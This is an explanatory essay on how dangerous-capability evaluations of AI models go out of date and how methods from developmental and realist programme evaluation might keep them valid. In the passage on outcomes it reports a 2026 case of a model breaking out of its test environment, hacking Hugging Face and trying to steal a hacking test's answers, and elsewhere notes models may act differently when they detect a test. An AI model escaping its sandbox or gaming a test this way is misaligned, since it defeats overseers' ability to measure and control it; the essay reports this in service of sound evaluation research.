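# Designing dangerous-capability evaluations that stay valid as AI models and their use change

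## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and why they go out of date

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system has abilities that could substantially help cause severe harm. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests on the most capable general-purpose models, mostly before release. The tests usually cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive hacking, and AI research that a model carries out on its own. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and what protections it needs.

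AI models, the software around them and the ways people use them all change within months, so a result from January may by June no longer support the evaluator's original conclusion.

### Capability, safeguards and inclination

Suppose a model can write working code that breaks into a hospital's network. A capability evaluation should establish this by having a skilled person try hard to get the model to write the code. A safeguard test checks whether a stranger using the public product can get the code despite the refusals and filters the developer has added. Testers often call such attempts red-teaming, though the term has several meanings. A propensity test examines what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for harm, such as whether it would break into a system to finish an unrelated task.

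The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice from an industry body of AI developers, covers capability testing but not methods for testing safeguards or alignment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes developers using "capability assessments" for tests of capability, safeguards and alignment, so readers of a safety report have to check which kind of test produced a given number. The distinction matters because if a thief copies the model or a user defeats its filters, the safeguards no longer protect against misuse but the capability remains. Some developers therefore keep a version of the model that refuses less often, since scoring a refusal as a failure would make the model look less capable than it is.

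*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) paired tests of what a model can do with tests of what it is inclined to do, and argued that the results should guide decisions on training, release and security. Companies soon tied such tests to public commitments. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that the early Anthropic and Google DeepMind documents relied on a "safety buffer", meaning that the companies planned to test early and often enough to see warning signs before a dangerous ability arrived. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had frameworks by April 2025, and the first three companies have all revised theirs.

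### From threat model to safeguard

An evaluator needs several steps to get from a worry to a decision. The steps below follow a biology example from an explainer on safety evaluations by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and also draw on the Forum's account of industry practice.

1. **Threat model.** Experts describe who might cause harm and how. Here the concern is that a person without training uses a model to make a biological weapon. The experts break the scenario into stages and look for bottlenecks, the stages at which most attempts would fail today. Suppose they settle on practical laboratory skill.
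2. **Task.** Nobody can test this by making a weapon, so the evaluator picks a safe stand-in, such as questions about why a virology experiment went wrong.
3. **Score.** The model answers the questions, and the evaluator compares its share of correct answers with that of human specialists.
4. **Threshold.** A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which specified safeguards or decisions are due. The evaluator might place it at the specialists' own score and treat a result well below that as a sign that the bottleneck still holds.
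5. **Safeguard.** If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds filters, tightens security around the model, restricts access or orders more demanding tests.

Each step rests on a judgement that could be wrong. The first assumes that the experts have found the right bottleneck, but they might not have. In the Forum's example, experts agree that thinking up a new biological threat is the hard part, and the model fails at it but still helps an attacker in some way nobody tested. The fourth assumes that the danger becomes unacceptable only as the model nears expert level. Even if all these judgements are right, the score measures only what the model can do, and harm also depends on materials, facilities and defences. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that evaluation results alone cannot express risk, and they find little guidance on how to combine those results with the other information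 a risk estimate needs.

Developers rarely go through the full procedure for every model. A new model that scores consistently below one already judged safe may need only that comparison. If the comparison is not enough, the evaluator tests the bottlenecks directly. If none of them would still stop an attacker who has the model, the evaluator can simulate a large part of the attack, for example by giving novices a harmless version of the laboratory work and comparing those who have the model with those who do not. This is the most expensive and slowest test, but it depends least on the experts having picked the right bottleneck.

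### What a score can support

Two people can test the same model and report very different scores, because scores also depend on the test set-up. The **scaffold** is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. A simple scaffold lets the model run its code, read the error message and try again. **Elicitation** is the effort testers make to get the model's best performance, such as trying fifty phrasings of a request where a casual user would try one.

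A low score can then mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart explain that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. Success on a task proves that the model can do at least that much, but no known method shows that testers have brought out everything a model can do.

Taken strictly, this would mean that no evaluation could ever show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The Forum answers that testers need to match only what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve, with some margin for future techniques. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse by people, provided that the testers are better than the attackers. They think testers are likely to be better than amateurs but doubt that they are better than states, and they judged the evaluations of 2024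 too weak to provide assurance. They reject the argument when the threat is a model acting against its developers, because the model could use abilities that no human tester had found. If testers work hard and still fail to elicit a capability, that is fair evidence that an unskilled attacker would fail too, but much weaker evidence that an intelligence agency would.

**Uplift** is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than with only the other tools available to them. An evaluator can measure it by giving one group of volunteers the model and the internet, giving a similar group only the internet, and comparing their results. The measurement is noisy because people vary a great deal. CSET cites a 2024 study of biological attack planning by the research organisation RAND, in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than whether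 they had access to a language model.

**Reliability** means that repeating a test gives much the same result. A chemistry test is unreliable if the score jumps when the tester rewords "How would you synthesise this compound?" as "What is the procedure for making it?"

**Validity** is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a test result. A perfectly reliable test can still lack validity. *Construct validity* is whether the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A model trained on the answers to a hacking test may do well on it without being able to hack. *External validity* is whether the result carries over outside the test. Many hacking tests use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a small practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Skill at these may not carry over to a company network with staff defending it. According to the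 Forum, developers often do too little to check the validity of the benchmarks (standard question sets) they use.

**Saturation** occurs when models score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them. If three successive models score 97, 98 and 98 per cent, the last may be far more capable than the first despite their nearly identical scores.

### Three things that change

An evaluation result holds for one model, in one scaffold, under certain assumptions about who will use it and how. Any of the three can change after the test.

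Test results can go out of date when the model changes. Good tests take weeks, so evaluators often work on a snapshot, a copy saved before training has finished. Suppose a snapshot fails the virology questions in March. The developer trains it further, adds the ability to read images, and releases it in May. A user can now show the model a photograph of a failed cell culture and ask what went wrong, which the March test did not cover. Developers have looked for automatic checks to confirm that a model has stayed close enough to its tested snapshot, but the Forum did not consider them reliable in 2025.

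A better scaffold can make a model more capable in practice without changing the model itself. In 2024, a new scaffold called Project Naptime raised the share of one class of software flaws that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit from 5 to 71 per cent, on tasks from an existing benchmark. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier score that the model was useless for such attacks was now wrong. Progress of this kind is often fastest just after release, when many outsiders begin to experiment. The Forum therefore suggests that developers might treat a result as valid for only a limited time.

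The *context of use* covers the people who use the model, the other tools they have and the protections in place. Suppose an evaluator clears a model that generates good ideas for attacks but cannot carry them out. A year later, another company releases a model that programs well but generates few ideas, and an attacker uses the two together. Evaluators who test one model at a time will miss the risk from this combination.

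Changes in context can also lower a model's measured danger. Uplift is how much a model helps people compared with the other means they have, so it shrinks when those means improve, even if the model has not changed. Which other means to count is a policy question. California's law on advanced AI excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk information that the public can get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's dangerous answers merely by showing that a competitor's model gives them too.

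### Two opposite failures

An evaluation regime is the standing set of tests, thresholds, retest rules and decision rules, along with the people responsible for them. Those who run one can respond to all this change in two simple ways, and both fail.

Evaluators can freeze the protocol, giving every model the same tasks in the same scaffold. This makes scores easy to compare and prevents the developer from adjusting the test to suit the result. But the test saturates as models improve. Once every new model passes the threshold by a wide margin, the score no longer helps anyone decide which of them needs stronger protection. Attackers also adopt better scaffolds, so the test increasingly understates the danger. And the task list covers only the threats its writers had thought of. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model trained partly on genetic data, which might notice biological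 threats that human experts have missed. A frozen set of questions about known threats would not detect that ability.

Evaluators can instead revise the protocol whenever it seems out of date, but a threshold set for the old test may not suit the new one. Suppose a company announces that any model scoring 60 per cent or more on its hacking test will get strict access controls. Its new model scores 68. Staff then discover that some of the tasks had leaked into the training data, and they replace them with new, harder ones. The model now scores 47, and because the threshold is still 60, the company releases it without the controls.

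The staff may have been right to replace the tasks. But 60 per cent on the new test represents a different level of ability from 60 per cent on the old one, and nobody has worked out how the two relate. An outsider also cannot tell from the two scores whether the company repaired a faulty test or looked for one that its model would pass. *Goalpost moving* means changing a threshold or its interpretation after seeing results, so that the verdict or its consequences change. In this example, the company changed the meaning of the published number by replacing the tasks, although the number itself stayed the same.

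Using outside assessors does not remove the problem if the developer controls them. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what it would examine, and in some cases could block publication of unfavorable results.

Updating a test to keep it relevant tends to break some comparisons with past results, and rules that protect those comparisons tend to delay updates. Ziosi and colleagues write that the field has no consensus on how to design assessments that stay both valid and reproducible while the systems under test keep changing, and they list this as an open problem.

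### What the law now requires

Several laws and codes now require the largest developers to put their evaluation commitments in writing. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a published framework with capability thresholds, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, signed in its final form on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has many similar provisions, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, developers who sign the voluntary Code of Practice commit to a written safety framework, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them whether or not they sign. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce that requirement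 on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January contains the same rule. This rule makes it harder for a company to revise its framework quietly, but the company still sets its own thresholds, and swapping test tasks, as in the invented example, might not count as a change to the framework.

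The EU Code mainly discourages developers from freezing their evaluation methods. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and match both the likely misusers and the expected use of the model. A developer that keeps testing with an old scaffold will eventually fall short of that standard, even if it follows its own protocol exactly.

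## Developmental and realist evaluation

Evaluators of social programmes had to choose between a fixed protocol and a freely revised one decades before AI testers did. A training scheme rarely stays the same throughout a study, and a crime-prevention project that works in one town may fail in the next. Evaluators developed two approaches in response to these problems. In *developmental evaluation*, they follow a programme as it changes and adapt their questions and methods to it. In *realist evaluation*, they investigate what works, for whom, in which circumstances and through which mechanism, so that a result from one setting can inform a decision about another.

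### A programme that would not stand still

In *Developmental Evaluation Defined and Positioned*, the evaluator Michael Quinn Patton (2010) traces developmental evaluation to a leadership programme for small rural communities in Minnesota. The first half of Patton's five-year contract was for formative evaluation, which helps a programme improve, and the second half was for summative evaluation, which judges whether the programme works and should continue.

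During the first half, the staff widened recruitment, added to the curriculum and set up support for graduates. Patton then told them to stop making changes, because an evaluator can credit results to a programme only if every new group goes through the same version. They refused because immigrants were moving into the area, the internet was arriving, and each group of participants needed something different. Patton asked when they would want the summative evaluation, and the director answered "Never", at least if it meant standardising the programme. Patton made up the term "developmental evaluation" on the spot.

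In *Emergent Developmental Evaluation Developments*, Patton (2021) dates the first article on developmental evaluation to 1992. In a second article, in 1994, Patton predicted that the approach would become an important option as the world grew more complex. The first book on it came out in 2011.

| | Formative | Summative | Developmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How can we improve this programme before we judge it? | Does it work, and should others adopt it? | What should we change or build next? |
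| The programme meanwhile | Moves towards a settled model | Stays fixed | Keeps changing, with no final model in view |
| The evaluator | Usually keeps a distance | Usually keeps a distance | Joins the team |
| Product | Advice on improvements | An overall verdict | Quick feedback and a record of what changed |

Development also differs from improvement. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Evaluation for the Way We Work* explains that formative evaluation aims to make a programme better, while people developing a programme may change it without assuming that the change makes it better. Similarly, rewriting the hacking tasks in an AI test does more than remove the old set's faults.

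### The evaluator inside the team

In Minnesota, Patton and two colleagues joined the programme's design team, alongside psychologists, trainers and a funder. The three evaluators' job was to bring data and searching questions to the team's discussions and help it decide what to try next. For this to work, feedback has to arrive within days or a couple of weeks.

In each yearly cycle, the programme changed, the changes raised new questions, and the evaluators chose new methods to answer them. Over the years they used surveys, field observation, interviews, case studies and cost analyses. In developmental evaluation, evaluators can also devise new measures as unexpected outcomes appear, and they track the main decisions and their consequences. The Minnesota arrangement lasted more than six years and never produced a summative evaluation or a final report. The board of the foundation that funded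 the programme instead used the evaluators' record of changes and results to decide whether to renew its funding.

Sometimes the team has to revise the question as well as the method. Patton borrows a distinction from the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. In *single-loop learning*, people correct their actions to meet a goal, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating on and off. In *double-loop learning*, they also question the assumptions behind the goal. Patton's example comes from an American military hospital early in the Iraq War, where doctors were reviewing statistics on eye injuries. They were having considerable success in saving soldiers from blindness, but they also asked why there were so many severe injuries. They learned from their patients that soldiers found their protective goggles too ugly to wear, which statistics on surgery alone would not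 have shown. The doctors recommended a better-looking model, soldiers wore it more often, and injuries fell.

An AI tester who replaces leaked hacking tasks with new ones is doing single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, the tester would ask whether the ability those tasks test, breaking into practice systems, is still what limits attackers.

Patton wrote in 2010 that developmental evaluation has a "small and demanding" niche. It suits situations in which nobody yet knows what will work and the people involved disagree about how to proceed. In 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, Patton wrote that all evaluators must now become developmental evaluators. The earlier position is the better guide for testing AI, because a decision about whether to release a model needs a test that stays the same long enough to produce a result. In one of Patton's original uses, a team works developmentally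 on a new idea until it is stable enough for ordinary evaluation. AI testers could develop a new set of tasks in the same way, then stop changing it before running the tests that inform the release decision.

### Context, mechanism and outcome

Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley introduced realist evaluation in 1997. According to BetterEvaluation's online guide *Realist evaluation*, they argued that decision-makers need to know for whom a programme works and in which circumstances, not only whether it works. Their basic tool is the **context-mechanism-outcome statement**, a testable claim that in a given context a given mechanism produces a given outcome.

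Realists hold that a programme works by offering people resources or opportunities, and that its results come from how people respond. The mechanism is this response, including the reasoning behind it. A parenting course may change what mothers do but not what fathers do, because the two groups have different ideas of a parent's role and so reason differently about what the course offers.

The standard illustration is gunpowder. A spark makes it explode if the powder is dry and in a confined space, but has little effect if the powder is wet. The UK government's *Supplementary Guide* to realist evaluation, last updated in July 2025, treats the dry, confined space as the context, the spark as the mechanism and the explosion as the outcome. Yet the guide also defines a mechanism as a programme's resources combined with people's response to them. By that definition, the spark is only half of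 the mechanism, and the other half is the powder's chemical make-up, which gives it the capacity to explode. Someone who tested only wet powder would learn nothing about that capacity.

Realist evaluation is cyclical. The evaluators start with a theory of how the programme should work, often taken from its designers or from earlier research. They turn the theory into several context-mechanism-outcome statements and choose the most important to test. They then collect evidence on those, comparing results between groups and places. They use the evidence to revise the theory, and a later study can test the revised version somewhere else.

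Realists also hope to apply the theory in other settings. They do not expect the effect to be the same size there, because a mechanism works only where the context allows it. Pawson and Tilley recommended theories of the "middle range", specific enough to test and general enough to apply to more than one programme. "Burglars avoid houses where they expect to get caught" is a claim of this kind. "Window stickers cut burglary in these villages" is too narrow, and "people respond to incentives" is too broad to act on.

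### Why marking property reduced burglary

The burglary example comes from a real evaluation that the *Supplementary Guide* describes. Police had long encouraged people to mark their belongings to show who owned them, and researchers identified four ways in which this might work:

- **Disposal:** thieves find marked goods harder to sell, because buyers can see that they are stolen.
- **Detection:** police can more easily prove that goods are stolen, so they catch and convict more thieves.
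- **Return:** police know whose goods they have recovered and can give them back.
- **Deterrence:** burglars expect trouble selling the goods or a greater risk of prosecution, and stay away.

A researcher then ran a trial to test each explanation. She chose three fairly isolated villages, where burglars could not easily move on to the next street. Police visited every house to invite the occupants to take part, and the scheme had extensive local publicity.

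Burglaries fell by a statistically significant amount, and the evidence tended to support deterrence. The researcher suggested that the window stickers showing that a household had joined, rather than the marks themselves, might have deterred burglars.

A plain before-and-after study could have found the same fall, but it would have been much less useful to other towns. If deterrence is the right explanation, a town that marks everyone's property without telling anyone should expect little benefit. If the stickers caused the fall, a town might get most of the benefit without marking anything. The trial could not test whether stickers alone would be enough, because the villages had marking, stickers and publicity all at once. Its findings also may not apply to a city, where burglars have plenty of other houses to choose from.

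In a larger evaluation, the theories changed over several rounds. Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence was a £15.7 million British aid programme that helped officials in 12 countries use research when making policy. Evaluators from the consultancy Itad interviewed 567 people over three years, according to BetterEvaluation. They began with 19 statements about what would work where. After dropping some, merging others and adding new ones, they had 15 after the first year's data and tested 14 in the second year. The final report presented five. In one of these, outside experts help officials build a tool for a problem the officials already recognise, and the officials adopt the tool because it shows them that evidence is useful.

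The team cut its 14 statements to five so that it could study fewer claims in more depth, and the funder's interests guided the choice. The cut therefore does not mean that the evidence refuted the other nine. Readers of such a report need to know which claims failed and which the evaluators stopped pursuing.

### What AI testers can borrow

Developmental evaluation can help organise the search for threats that current tests miss by giving someone on the testing team the standing job of asking whether the tests still address the right question. It also offers a reason to take notes early. Patton describes a study at Canada's International Development Research Centre which found that staff learned most in the first nine months of five-year programmes and that much of this learning went unrecorded. Testers working with a new model or scaffold probably face the same risk. They may discover in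 the first weeks which prompts and tools bring out its abilities, but forget to write down what failed.

Realist evaluation is more useful for interpreting results, especially mixed ones. In a study like RAND's on biological attack planning, where participants' expertise varied, an average could hide that the model helped novices a great deal and experts not at all. A realist evaluator would compare these groups and interview people about how they used the model, when they trusted it and where they got stuck. The randomised comparison would still measure how much the model helped, while the interviews would give evidence about why, which evaluators need to judge whether attackers with other skills or tools would get the same help.

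How an outcome came about also matters when no human user takes part. In July 2026, an OpenAI model was taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with its cyber safeguards switched off. It broke out of its closed test environment, hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to steal the test's answers. A high score could have come from solving the tasks or from copying the solutions, and the testers could not have told which from the score alone.

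### Where the analogy strains

In a social programme, the mechanism is a person's response to what the programme offers. A misuse test involves two responses: the user decides what to ask and what to believe, and the model answers according to its training and instructions. If the model recognises that it is being tested, it may behave differently than it would with a real user. People also behave differently when observed, but an evaluator can track burglary figures in a village without the burglars knowing about the study. Interviewing a model is also less reliable than asking an official why she adopted a new tool, because the model's explanation of its behaviour may not describe what produced it.

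Lack of outcome data is a more serious obstacle, and the *Supplementary Guide* lists it among the reasons not to use realist evaluation at all. The researcher in the villages could count burglaries, but nobody can run a trial that counts biological attacks. AI testers can measure success at a harmless stand-in task, but they still have to judge what that success implies about real harm. The problem is smaller for hacking, where real attacks happen often enough to study.

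Developmental evaluation conflicts with AI testing over whether to compare outcomes with and without an intervention. Patton considers it meaningless, in a complex and changing situation, to ask what would have happened without the programme, because too many things vary at once. Uplift is such a comparison, however, so an evaluator who gave it up could describe what users did with a model but could not estimate how much danger the model added.

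The two fields also differ in how fully the evaluator can support the aims of the organisation. In Patton's account, the developmental evaluator supports the values and vision of the people running the programme. That is reasonable when they are trying to help homeless people and the evaluator shares that aim. But an AI company's aims include releasing its model, and a dangerous-capability evaluator may have to recommend against release.

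The Itad evaluators had three years and hundreds of interviews, but AI testers may have only months before a company replaces a model. They could use a much smaller version of the method, with a few statements per threat that they carry over from one model to the next.

### Who has proposed this for AI

Schwartz and Waters (2026) make the most explicit proposal in *Real-World AI Evaluation*. They describe FRAME, a forum at Virginia State University that is building a system to observe thousands of people using commercial AI products in realistic tasks. Participants report how they used the product, worked around its failures or gave up on it. Automated scripts run the same tasks without people, to show how the model performs under ideal conditions. Schwartz and Waters name realist evaluation as one of FRAME's foundations and adopt the realist question of what works for whom.

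Comparing people with scripts on the same tasks could also be useful for evaluating dangerous capabilities. If a script gets a working answer and novices with the same model do not, the model has the ability but those users cannot yet draw it out. FRAME concentrates on everyday questions, such as whether a tool saves staff time or creates extra work, and Schwartz and Waters do not specify exact formulas for its measures.

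Two papers borrow parts of this thinking. *Reality Check* (2025) proposes starting each evaluation with a theory of change, which sets out the problem, the goals and the steps expected to lead to those goals. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) proposes that evaluators describe "linking mechanisms", the routes by which an AI system's behaviour affects the world through the people who use it. For example, a busy recruiter might simply take the candidates the system ranks highest, a shortcut that would not show up in tests of the model alone. Linking mechanisms are similar to mechanisms in realist evaluation, but they cover the system's behaviour as well as the person's response.

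These proposals are about ordinary use of AI. Nobody appears to have published a dangerous-capability evaluation that follows either the developmental or the realist method from start to finish. The case for using these methods to evaluate dangerous capabilities rests on analogy and on their record with social programmes. That record was slow to accumulate for developmental evaluation. *Developmental Evaluation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, collected the experiences of eighteen evaluators who had used the approach, and noted that very little research existed on how anyone other than Patton understood or applied it.

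### Objections and replies

Patton openly gives up the evaluator's independence in developmental evaluation. Developmental evaluators earn trust through a good relationship with the team whose work they assess, rather than by keeping their distance as traditional evaluators do, and they reach their conclusions jointly with that team. In AI, this could reproduce the developer control over assessors that Ziosi and colleagues described in early audits.

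Patton replies that people are more likely to act on findings when they have helped to produce them. The developmental evaluator also need not be an employee. The World Food Programme, the United Nations food agency, used an external team to evaluate its response to the pandemic. The team worked closely with the agency's own evaluation office and discussed its conclusions and their implications with groups inside the agency. Such close involvement is a good way to improve an organisation, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether a company's model has crossed a threshold. An embedded evaluator can help to design tests and find blind spots, provided that somebody else makes that decision. FRAME has a related safeguard. Sponsors may pay for studies and pose questions, but the university's policies govern the methods and decisions about publication.

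**Vague mechanisms.** The *Supplementary Guide* concedes that evaluators often cannot observe mechanisms. They infer mechanisms from patterns in the results, and a resourceful evaluator can find a plausible explanation for almost any pattern after the fact. The best defence is to write down rival explanations beforehand and look for evidence that distinguishes between them, as the property-marking researcher did.

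AI testers have the advantage that they can run the same model hundreds of times, removing one tool or changing one instruction to see whether the result changes. No one could run the villages again without the stickers. Rerunning the model works well for finding which part of a scaffold produced a success, but it cannot explain how human users behave, and it becomes unreliable if the model reacts to the changes as signs of a test.

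**Replication.** An evaluation that uses new methods every year is hard for others to repeat. Realist studies are also hard to repeat because they depend on which cases the evaluators select and how they interpret interviews. Realists accept that no evaluation can produce findings that hold everywhere. They want others to test the same theory in a new setting, perhaps with different methods. If several studies with different tasks all find that a model helps novices only when it can see photographs of their work, they support the explanation more strongly than one study repeated exactly.

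This reply is sound for explanations, but it does not help a regulator who needs to know whether this year's model is more capable than last year's. Testers also have to keep some tasks and settings unchanged to make that comparison.

**Accountability.** Constant adaptation makes it hard to hold anyone to a promise. Patton wants innovators to be accountable to their own values rather than to outside authorities with criteria set in advance, and says that funders "must buy into" what the team develops and learns. The Minnesota foundation could do this because it could read the reports and stop paying. People at risk from a dangerous AI model have no such choice, and a developer's sincere belief that it is living up to its values does little to protect them.

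Developmental evaluators can answer that they keep a fuller record than most, since they document each major change and its consequences. In the invented case of the company that replaced its leaked hacking tasks, an outsider could have used such a record to see when and why the company replaced them. The record would not have stopped the release, because that takes rules fixed before the results come in and someone outside the testing team with the power to enforce them.

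## Writing down the claim a test is meant to support

The first step in designing a dangerous-capability evaluation is to write down the claim the test is meant to support, because the choice of tasks, scaffold and volunteers depends on it. The evaluator also needs this claim to set rules before the results come in.

AI companies have often skipped writing down the claim a test is meant to support. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published results in which their models often did well on dangerous-capability tests, but usually did not explain why those results still indicated safety.

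### From a score to a decision

Specialists in educational testing use a method called *argument-based validation*, which Michael Kane developed. In Kane's view, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. A written driving test may support the conclusion that someone knows the road signs, but not that they can drive safely at night.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the method to machine learning and divides the work into two parts. In the *interpretation or use argument*, the evaluator states the conclusion and every inference that leads from the score to it. In the *validity argument*, the evaluator weighs the evidence for and against the assumption behind each inference. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the method, describes four inferences, which the table applies to a test of hacking ability.

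| Inference | Assumption behind it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from what the model did to its score | The scoring program counts only real successes | The model finds the answer in a file the testers left behind |
| Generalisation: from these tasks to all tasks of the same kind | The tasks are numerous and varied enough | Most of the tasks involve one type of software |
| Extrapolation: from the test to real life | Skill on practice systems carries over to real networks | Real networks have staff who notice intruders |
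| Decision: from real-life ability to action | This level of ability calls for these safeguards | The safeguards do not address the way attackers would use the model |

Strong evidence for one inference cannot make up for weak evidence for another. Running the same tasks a thousand times would give a very precise score but no information about real networks.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, a policy research centre in Washington, cites a study in which non-experts wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet. But in a trial where 153 people did practical laboratory work, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multi-stage task. An evaluator who had inferred laboratory success from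 written plans would have gone beyond the evidence.

A broader conclusion also needs more evidence. "This model does not help untrained people find this type of software flaw" is much easier to support than "this model does not help anyone with hacking".

### When two sound studies do not add up

Evaluators often build their argument from studies by different people. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, shows that two inferences can each be well supported and still not combine into a longer one. Reynolds compares the end point of one study with the starting point of the next on five features: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Wherever they differ, the evaluator needs further evidence to connect them.

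Some sellers of legal research software advertised their AI tools as free of invented citations because the tools searched a trusted database. They based this claim on one component, the database search, and had no observations of the finished product. Researchers later tested tools from two large suppliers and found false or unsupported statements in the answers to more than 17 per cent of queries.

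A chain can also break when all five features match. Reynolds imagines several AI systems that draft legal memos, which lawyers then correct. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft and Z the state of the final memo. Predicting the final memo from the benchmark score requires this sum over every possible state of the draft:

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

One study may provide the last term, the chance of each kind of draft at a given score. A second study, of how well lawyers correct drafts, provides only P(Z | D), which leaves out the benchmark score. The evaluator can use P(Z | D) in place of the probability that includes the score only if the score gives no further information about the lawyers' success once the state of the draft is known. This condition fails if weak systems invent citations that any lawyer would catch, while strong systems leave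 out an important case and nobody notices.

The same mistake is easy to make with hacking. An evaluator might multiply a model's success rate on practice systems by a separate estimate of how often intruders escape notice. The result will be too low if more capable models are also better at escaping notice.

### The assumptions to declare

Barnett and Thiergart want evaluators to declare and justify the assumptions on which their conclusions rest. Three of these concern models that already exist:

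- **Complete threat modelling:** the evaluators have considered every serious way in which the model could cause harm.
- **Valid proxy tasks:** a model that fails the stand-in tasks would also fail at the real activity.
- **Adequate elicitation:** the testers have brought out at least as much ability as an attacker, or the model itself, could.

Forecasts about future models also rest on the assumption that simpler warning-sign abilities will appear before the dangerous ones. Evaluators cannot check this directly because they can test only current models.

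Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions cannot be well justified at present. Nobody can show that a list of threats is complete, and they find the elicitation assumption plausible only for amateur attackers. Evaluators can at least gather evidence about a proxy task by checking whether people who are good at the real activity also do well on it.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to attach such assumptions to an argument. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The template starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into claims specific enough to test. At each step it adds a side-claim, such as "these tasks represent real conditions", and lists *defeaters*, or reasons the argument might fail. One defeater is that evaluators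 under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on.

They also partly address the problem of unknown threats. For familiar kinds of attack, the developer tests the easiest ones first, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The developer watches for new kinds of attack after release, with written plans for revising the safety case and taking the model offline. This works poorly for models that anyone can download, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

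Stating an assumption does not make it true. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they give no evidence for a few of their assumptions, so readers at least know which ones to question. An evaluator should be equally open and mark every assumption that lacks evidence as "unsupported".

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

One genuine success is enough to show that a model has a capability, provided the test resembles the real activity, because a success sets a lower bound on what the model can do.

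Ruling a capability out is harder, because every assumption in the previous list has to hold and the model has to fail enough times. If an agent fails all of *n* independent attempts, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). After 20 failures that is about 14 per cent. After 200 failures it is about 1.5 per cent, but an attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one success. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting the expected cost of each success where testers can measure it, since even a low success rate matters if attempts are cheap.

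Failing an easy test is better evidence that a model lacks an ability than failing a hard one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives the example of a multiple-choice test on fixing failed laboratory work, on which science undergraduates score 60 per cent. A model that scores less than that almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A model that scores 60 per cent or more might have the skill, but further tests would be needed to show that it does.

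As models improve, they pass the easy tests, which then can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes companies responding with gradually harder tests, while experts still disagree about whether passing them would prove danger. The results can then neither confirm a capability nor rule it out, as Anthropic has reported for some of its models.

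Evaluators therefore need a third verdict besides yes and no. Reynolds uses "supported", "defeated" and "unresolved", under a rule set before the test. In an invented example, a law firm will accept AI-assisted memos if fewer than 3 per cent have a serious defect after review:

- With 1 defective memo in 200, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound is 2.35 per cent, so the claim is supported.
- With 2 in 200, the upper bound is 3.11 per cent, so the claim is unresolved.
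- With 18 in 200, the lower bound is 5.9 per cent, so the claim is defeated.

The evaluator also has to decide in advance what follows from "unresolved". Otherwise a developer in a hurry can treat it as a pass.

### Three kinds of claim

The evaluator should also state which kind of claim the test supports, because each kind needs a different set-up. OpenAI distinguishes three.

| Claim | Set-up it needs | What the result does not show |
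|---|---|---|
| **Elicited capability:** the model can do this when testers try hard to bring the ability out | The strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have | The model's upper limit, if its score is still rising as the budget grows |
| **Safeguard performance:** the protections withstand this kind of attack | The strongest attack that the relevant adversary could realistically mount | Whether the model lacks the ability underneath |
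| **Comparison:** one model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared scaffold or a set of scaffolds fixed beforehand | The best that either model can do |

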